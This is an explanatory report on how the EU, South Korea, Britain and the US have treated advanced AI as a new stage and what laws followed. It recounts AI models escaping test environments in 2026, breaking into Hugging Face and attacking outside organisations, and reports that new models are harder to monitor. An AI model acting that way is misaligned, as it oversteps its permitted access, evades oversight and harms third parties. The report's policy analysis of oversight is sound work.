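# How governments have called advanced AI a new technological stage, and the laws that followed

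## What governments mean by a new stage of AI, and how a statement becomes law

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise take human thought, such as writing, translating or recognising a face. For years governments dealt with it mainly through laws on other subjects, including data protection, discrimination and the safety of medical devices. From 2023, several began to say that the most capable AI systems differ enough from earlier technology to need rules of their own. Their responses have varied widely. Some passed laws that carry fines, and the US president renamed the technology by order. The British government has spoken about the dangers as gravely as any other, but it still has no law on the most capable models.

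### Frontier models, training compute and superintelligence

Officials usually call advanced AI "frontier AI". The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published in October 2023, defines it as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write code and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow one such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does one kind of work. In 2023 frontier models were mainly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

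The word "today's" can be read in two ways. Literally, it fixes the threshold at the level of October 2023, which a great many models now exceed. Governments mostly use it to mean a threshold that rises with the best models, so the models that qualify keep changing. The British discussion paper of 2023 said that AI agents, meaning systems that take long sequences of actions towards a goal without human involvement, "often get stuck in loops". Three years later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", in a letter that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces in part. A loose definition does little harm in a discussion paper, but in a statute it would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

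That is one reason lawmakers turn to a quantity they can count. Developers build a language model in two phases. During pre-training, the model predicts the next word across millions or billions of documents and is adjusted after each error. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, curated datasets to shape its behaviour. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both phases, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common way to estimate it is to multiply six by the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and by the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴, operations.

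A developer can estimate how much compute training will use before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The UK government reported in 2023 that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and that models' skill at predicting the next word improved steadily as compute rose. It was much harder to predict which abilities would appear and when. Compute can therefore serve as a threshold for deciding which models or companies a law covers, and governments have set that threshold at different figures. But compute measures the size of the training effort and only indirectly the danger of the resulting model.

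"Superintelligence" refers to AI more advanced than today's frontier systems that would far exceed human ability in most intellectual tasks. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee discussed such machines and concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change covers federal agencies' websites, reports and policy documents but does not alter existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). When a US agency writes "Super Intelligence", it may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies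 to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

### Three claims that official statements run together

Ministers who talk about advanced AI tend to make three claims in one breath. There is the claim of a new stage: advanced AI differs in kind, or sharply in degree, from earlier technology. There is the claim of a legal gap, that existing law does not cover it. And there is the claim that the country needs a national statute now. An invented statement shows how they come apart:

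> Advanced AI will change this country as deeply as electricity did. Our regulators lack the powers to deal with some of its risks. We do not yet know which rules would reduce those risks, so we will not introduce a bill this year. Instead, we will test the models and ask developers for commitments.

A minister could say this without contradiction. It accepts a new stage, concedes a gap, and refuses a statute for the time being.

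In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, predicted that AI would bring a transformation as far-reaching as the industrial revolution and mentioned a remote risk that humanity could lose control of it altogether. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". But he was also alarmed that even the developers did not always know what their models might become capable of, and he argued that the state should not leave them "marking their own homework". The same lack of knowledge supports both caution about the technology and caution about legislation, and much of the later argument between governments depends on which of the two a speaker means.

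A new stage of AI does not by itself create a gap in the law. Much law governs conduct whatever tools people use, so fraud with a powerful AI system is still fraud. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, in the text that the Federal Register made public, tells the attorney general to prioritise existing criminal statutes against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, and it creates no new offence. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) uses a fictional case to show where a gap might lie. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's model that had learned from biased hiring records. A rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim. Equality law applies to the accountancy firm without much trouble, but it is harder to apply to anyone further up the supply chain, where the fault arose and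 where someone could have fixed it.

Even if the gap is real, it does not follow that a legislature should act this year. In the same document, British ministers wrote that the pace of progress in AI had been "unlike any previous technology", and that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems faced "the least clear legal responsibilities" of anyone in the field. They predicted "legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". But they would introduce a bill only if they doubted that all the relevant companies would honour voluntary measures, if existing powers could not deal with the risk, and if they had found a targeted rule that would reduce the risk considerably without unduly slowing innovation and competition. They argued that a rule introduced too soon might miss the risk and quickly go out of date.

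These conditions are reasonable for almost any law, but they place the whole burden of proof on the case for acting. Understanding of AI may also never "mature" in the sense the ministers had in mind, because the technology changes every few months. A government that takes seriously the claim that AI has reached a new stage has some reason to consider the risks of waiting as well.

A law on AI is weak evidence that lawmakers believe the technology has reached a new stage. A legislature can ban sexual deepfakes without deciding whether AI has entered a new era, and a country may well pass an AI statute while regarding the technology as ordinary software. Grave speeches about AI are also weak evidence that a law will follow.

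### The instruments, and how easily each comes undone

A government that decides to do something has several forms to choose from.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone its text covers, with courts to enforce it | Another statute or, in some countries, a court ruling |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, under a power that a statute grants | Those whom the parent statute allows it to cover | The same minister or agency, by the procedure the statute sets; a court, if the rule exceeds the power |
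| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies and officials | A later president's signature |
| Voluntary accord | Governments and companies, or companies alone | Nobody, in court | Any party can walk away |
| Technical institute | A government department | Nobody, unless a statute gives it powers | The department can close it or cut its budget |

The European Union uses the word "regulation" differently from the table above. An EU regulation is a law that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments normally pass together and that applies directly in every member state. The EU's AI Act is formally a regulation, but it is a statute in the table's terms.

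Much American AI policy rests on executive orders. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes these as directives that require officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action. A president can use an order to bind private companies only where a statute already grants that power, and cannot use one to change the statute. For that reason or a similar one, the first AI order of Trump's second term (Federal Register, 2025) takes its definition of AI from the US Code, which the later change of name did not alter. A federal statute can also override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, but an executive order cannot do so on its own authority.

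A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order within hours of taking office. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to the government, and a few months later British ministers cited that requirement as an early example of binding rules. Donald Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says he eliminated the previous administration's AI policies "immediately upon returning to office".

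Voluntary accords are quicker still to make. Their defenders, including the UK government in 2024, say that they let a government learn what works before it fixes anything in law, which is a fair point when the subject is new. But the UK government also listed their weaknesses: competition between developers is intense, commercial incentives do not always match the public good, and the arrangement becomes much harder to run as more firms build highly capable systems. A technical institute has a similar limit. British ministers wrote that AISI, which they had founded as the AI Safety Institute, "is not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe, because it was unclear that the available techniques could justify doing so. If its testers find a dangerous capability, they raise it with the developer. The US Commerce Department has a comparable body, the Center for AI Standards and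 Innovation (CAISI).

A statute takes longer because a proposal must go through several stages and can stop at any of them. Typically a government publishes its plan and invites comments, officials draft a bill, and the legislature debates, amends and votes on it. The duties begin on a date set in the statute, often a year or more later. Ministers or agencies may then have to write the detailed rules, including the threshold. The British white paper of March 2023 led to a twelve-week consultation and a formal reply the following February, but not to a bill.

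### Bletchley, November 2023

Much of the official language dates from a few weeks in the autumn of 2023, when the British government was preparing the first international summit on AI safety. Its discussion paper on frontier AI carried a notice that it did not represent government policy. A second paper, by the Government Office for Science, called the definition of frontier AI the government's "chosen definition". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave his speech on AI on 26 October. Delegations met at Bletchley Park on 1 November and agreed a joint text.

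The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues describe the declaration as the first major one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

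The signatories saw "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, a term they extended to include narrow systems with harmful capabilities, which the British discussion paper had left out. They worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, partly because the capabilities in question "are not fully understood". They said the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their developers therefore had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should meet it through testing and other suitable measures.

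This is a rather modest claim of a new stage. The governments said that the strongest models bring risks of their own, but not that AI had broken with all earlier technology. They took no position on whether existing law was adequate. They said they would build "risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also encouraged developers to be transparent, and resolved to cooperate and to meet again. The text contains no duty to legislate, no deadline and no body to monitor compliance, which is probably why the United States, China and the European Union could all sign it.

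The next day a smaller group went a little further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records an agreement among ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that governments and developers should work together on testing the next generation of models. This agreement was also voluntary, and China is not listed as a participant.

### Where governments stood by December 2026

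The European Union and South Korea have gone furthest in legislating, with binding duties for the developers of the most capable models. Britain still describes AI as entering a new stage but has put off legislation. Andy Burnham warned of "a dangerous tipping point" and proposed an international compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Within a week, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was arguing that dealing with AI's risks is "not as easy" as passing a law, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). The White House has declared a new era, which it manages through an executive order and an accord with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies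 over regulating them.

Some legislators want much stricter controls than their governments do. They propose either an outright ban or licensing, which would require a developer to get official approval before releasing a model or, in some versions, before training it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. Japan, China, India and Australia combine industry promotion, rules for particular uses and existing laws in differing proportions.

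## The European Union and South Korea: binding duties for the most capable models

### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most other software alone. The Commission wanted its definition of AI to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". It wrote no separate rules for general-purpose models, which fitted the scheme badly because their developers had not chosen a particular use that the law could classify.

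The member governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, were already considering general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their drafts mentioned it from late 2021, at first mainly to keep it out of the law. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council settled on applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out how. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, voting for duties on the developers of all "foundation models", its name for large models trained on broad data. Developers would have had to test their models, reduce foreseeable risks and register the models in an EU database.

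France, Germany and Italy resisted in the final talks, arguing in November 2023 that the risks lay in applications and that codes of conduct would be enough for the developers of models. The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, but only developers of the most capable ones, which the law calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", would have to assess and reduce the dangers. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI* records, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

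### The case for a separate class

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament in September 2023 that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", which left "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". A month later, Rishi Sunak drew the opposite lesson from much the same uncertainty and said that Britain should not rush to regulate.

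In the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, EU legislators also considered who is able to fix a fault. They wrote in recital 101 that model developers have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain", because other companies build products on their models and need to understand them. The British government made much the same point with its example of the accountancy firm and its biased recruitment tool.

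That argument covers every general-purpose model. In recital 110, the legislators explained why they singled out the most capable ones. The risks they listed include "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors", help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They wrote that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". They also listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears word for word in the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, issued months earlier.

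The EU presents the new stage of AI as a difference of degree. A model faces extra duties if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that they do once training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these duties as a response to "risks of large-scale harm", including AI acting outside human control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

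The strongest argument for acting early concerns information. A government that waits for the risks to become clear needs evidence from inside the companies, and without a statute it has to rely on what they choose to share. The EU's experience supports this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that once the enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it.

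### Four duties, and the code that fills them in

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk.

The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from developing, selling or using the model. It must document any serious incident and report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also secure the model and the hardware that houses it, because anyone who steals the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) can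 run it without the developer's safeguards.

These instructions don't specify how much testing is enough or how soon "without undue delay" is. Independent experts filled in some of these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework stating in advance what levels of risk it will accept. It tests each new model, compares the results with those levels, and sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision to release the model. The code also requires a first report on an incident within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

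Some parts of the code remain hard to apply. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, divided into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for this division, which it describes as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

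Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign and argued that the code went well beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must show the AI Office in another way that it complies, so the code's main attraction is that it makes the regulator's expectations predictable.

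Under the Act, a developer that has done the assessment and filed its report decides for itself whether to release the model. It does not need a licence, but the Commission can intervene afterwards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

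The powers took effect just after the kind of incident they were meant to address. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. His complaint reflects badly on the law as well as on OpenAI, because a duty to report serious incidents had been in force for almost a year.

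The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes a change from a "very cooperative" approach to one that presumes companies have prepared.

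On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and by mid-October it had sent both companies requests about the summer's break-ins. In November it asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

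Enforcement has not gone beyond requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, but a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has announced no fine or recall under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time to build a first case, so the absence of a penalty proves little.

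### Whether the Act reaches a model that nobody has released

A more serious doubt is whether the Act's text covers a model that escapes during testing. Euronews raised this question in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

Huxiu bases the argument against the Commission on three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider", who owes the duties, is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties begin with release. A model that a laboratory is still testing, or never intends to sell, could then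 fall outside the law even if it were as capable as any in the world.

The same statute contains a counterargument. Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if nothing before release counted. According to recital 110, systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", and according to recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". According to Stanciuc's summary, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

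Recitals help a court interpret an article but cannot override one, and the exemption for research is in the articles. The Commission probably has a good case if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale in Europe, because the company then had a continuing duty to assess that model's risks. Its case looks much weaker for a model the company has never released. In 2023 legislators were thinking mainly of products, but by 2026 some of the worst incidents were happening in testing.

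### The Omnibus, and objections from both sides

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the main parts of the AI Act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models. They said that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European companies back. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that "there is no stop the clock". But in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone some of the Act's deadlines.

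The Omnibus, which became law in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Most of them had been due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission, while makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date on which the Commission could start enforcing them. As a result, the rules that negotiators added late are in operation before the rules on recruitment and credit scoring, around which the Commission built the original proposal.

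The Act's most demanding duties fall on the few companies that can afford to train frontier models, and most of them have signed a code that commits them to the work. This partly answers the complaint about cost. Under the Act's rules for models, a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model receives some information and does not have to assess systemic risk. It may well face heavy costs when the high-risk rules take effect, but those rules are a separate part of the law.

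Safety campaigners make nearly the opposite objection, that the AI Office is too weak to check what companies tell it. Days before the powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results.

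The Commission has responded that it is adding capacity. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Commission was expanding the AI Office, and the Commission has also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may matter more than staff numbers, since an outside inspector cannot easily know which test a company chose not to run. Still, the power to inspect a model is of little use without people able to do it, and the campaigners have the stronger argument on staffing so far.

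### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The government's reasons had more to do with industry than Europe's did. It wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers and hopes the law will help, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The law's stated purpose, in the translation that CoinGeek (2026) quotes, is "to protect human rights and dignity", improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. The government links protection to competitiveness because it expects people to adopt AI more readily if safeguards give them reason to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* (2026).

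This case for legislating early does not depend on the risk of catastrophe. If rules are coming anyway, companies would rather know them before they invest, and a country that hopes to sell AI abroad benefits from a reputation for safety. The same reasoning also explains why so much of the Act deals with promoting AI, from data centres to training data, and comparatively little with the most capable models.

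*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the legal safety duties for frontier AI a world-first legislative step. South Korea may have been the first single country to impose such duties by national statute, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

The Act separates "high-performance" AI from "high-impact" AI. High-impact systems are those used in areas such as health care or lending, where a mistake can seriously affect someone's life or rights. High-performance systems are the most capable ones, wherever people use them. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be both, in which case it has to meet both sets of requirements.

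Article 32 sets out the duties for high-performance systems, which the government's implementing decree defines as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that operators may have to take measures to protect users. These duties broadly resemble the EU's, but South Korea has no separate duty to secure the model against theft and no code as detailed as the EU's. The Act also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users.

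South Korea's penalties are far lighter than the EU's. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer. If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

The ministry is deferring both investigations and fines for at least a year, an approach it calls "minimum regulation", according to the US International Trade Administration. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. In the meantime, it runs a help desk and has published guidelines, including one on the safety of advanced AI. It has not announced a penalty against any developer of a high-performance system.

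### Korea's amendments, and the complaint that the law is vague

The National Assembly has continued to amend the Act. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 require public bodies to give AI products priority consideration and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Another amendment requires organisations to share training data produced in government projects (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*), but none of these changes tightens the duties on the most capable models.

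One pending bill would let the state designate and manage models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety. Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed it, one of nine bills to amend the Act that members of the Assembly introduced between late June and early August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). They argue that high-performance models have made new threats real, and that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no proper safety regime for dangerous models. This slightly understates Article 32, which does address advanced models, but its duty to file a risk assessment is much weaker than a power to designate and supervise a model.

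On 6 November, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before they write new ones. The main exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. The committee wants clearer standards for businesses rather than more duties. It would legislate quickly if misuse of AI began to threaten people's lives or basic rights in ways that existing law could not handle. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that Assembly members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. At the same meeting, the committee set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national AI plan.

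Companies' chief complaint about the Act is that they cannot tell whether it applies to them. Start-ups said so when it came into force, and the problem was still unresolved in November 2026, when Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, discussed it at a seminar in Seoul. She gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to decide on loans. The Act's duties apply to businesses that "provide" AI, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and merely uses AI. An applicant might then never learn that a machine had assessed the application, and so never challenge the result. Kang said the wording leaves this argument open, but did not say the bank would be right. She raised similar questions about insurance premiums, automated investment and cases in which an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI score.

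Another speaker, Jeong Jun-hwa of the Assembly's research service, said that the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators, or to compensate victims, when an AI agent causes harm. But Jeong also warned against adding rules merely because someone expects a problem, and wanted their social and economic effects assessed first (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

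The government's reply is the grace period, when companies can ask the help desk what a term means while the risk of a fine is low. The committee has also made clarity its priority. This is a sensible way to introduce a law, and most of the vagueness concerns high-impact uses, since the decree sets a numerical test for high-performance systems. The problem for the most capable models is the small sanctions. A company that trains such a model can easily understand its duty but could also easily pay the fine, so for now compliance depends largely on its wish to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

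## The United Kingdom: a new stage, but a law deferred

Britain has no equivalent to the EU's Article 55 or South Korea's Article 32. Since 2023 its ministers, first Conservative and then Labour, have described advanced AI in terms at least as grave as any used in Brussels or Seoul. In 2024 the new Labour government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced one.

### Principles for regulators, 2023 and 2024

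The white paper of March 2023 appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Conservative government used the paper to set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, would apply these principles under the laws they already enforced. Ministers gave the principles no legal force because they thought "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back innovation. They also wrote that specific rules for the large models behind chatbots would be "premature". They expected to later require regulators to take the principles into account, but never introduced that duty.

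This scheme suits AI with a specific use. The medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, and the data protection regulator can judge what a bank does with its customers' records. But no regulator was responsible for supervising the general-purpose model underlying both uses, and the white paper left central government to monitor that problem.

By the time ministers replied to the consultation in February 2024, they had come to accept that there was a gap in the law on frontier AI and that every country would eventually need legislation, but they still declined to introduce any. They announced just over £100 million in funding, most of it for research hubs and a partnership with the United States on responsible AI. Regulators received £10 million to build up their expertise, a small sum given that they were supposed to carry out the whole policy.

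### The bill that Labour promised

Labour campaigned in the July 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, and on 17 July the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, included a commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This did not commit ministers to introducing a law, and an AI bill was not among the roughly 40 bills the government listed that day.

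Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024 that the law would make the voluntary agreements on testing legally binding within the next year. It would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct from day to day.

Both changes addressed real weaknesses. Several companies had agreed at Bletchley to cooperate on testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind, among the leading developers, had given the institute any access to a model before release. Access improved later that year, but it still depended on each company's consent. Independence mattered because an institute inside a government department answers to ministers who are also trying to attract investment from the companies it tests, and it may find it awkward to publish bad news about them. Kyle's bill would have been short and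 would not have covered the many uses of AI that take up most of the EU's Act.

Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", close to what Sunak had said in 2023. In February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit on AI. Kyle also gave AISI its present name that month, and more emphasis on crime and national security. The Guardian reported in February that ministers, who had meant to publish the bill before Christmas, had postponed it, partly to align with the Trump administration.

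In June 2025 the newspaper reported another delay. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would deal with copyright as well as safety, and it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. Musicians, authors and members of the House of Lords had spent months fighting the government over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. The new plan combined a fairly simple measure, the testing of frontier models, with a very difficult one, settling the copyright dispute. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025 without publishing a bill.

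There was no King's Speech in 2025, because the session that opened in July 2024 ran on into 2026. The 2026–27 session brought no AI bill either. The government still had not announced one in mid-September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The only general AI bill to make much progress came from Lord Holmes, a Conservative backbench peer, who proposed a new AI authority. The House of Lords passed his bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when the election was called. He introduced it again in 2025. Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

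### Graver warnings in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, sat in the cabinet. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that AI was "one of the defining technologies of our age". He cited AISI's finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. He warned that there could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them.

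Narayan made the statement in response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He promised money, guidance and better cyber security, but no AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. A government spokesperson then told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", and added that any new measure would rest on evidence and address identified risks. This was the clearest official hint of the year that the law might need to change, but the spokesperson did not say how the government would decide that the framework was no longer sufficient.

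At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

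John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it copies protected work without permission, the owners may sue, but that is a commercial risk rather than a ban on training. Copyright law also doesn't address how dangerous a model is, so a developer that can afford the licences could lawfully train a very dangerous one. The copyright argument is the weakest that British ministers have offered for doing without a bill.

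In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described children working in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but the laws "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions "with deep expertise to act" as well as new laws. He said the country was about to "cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

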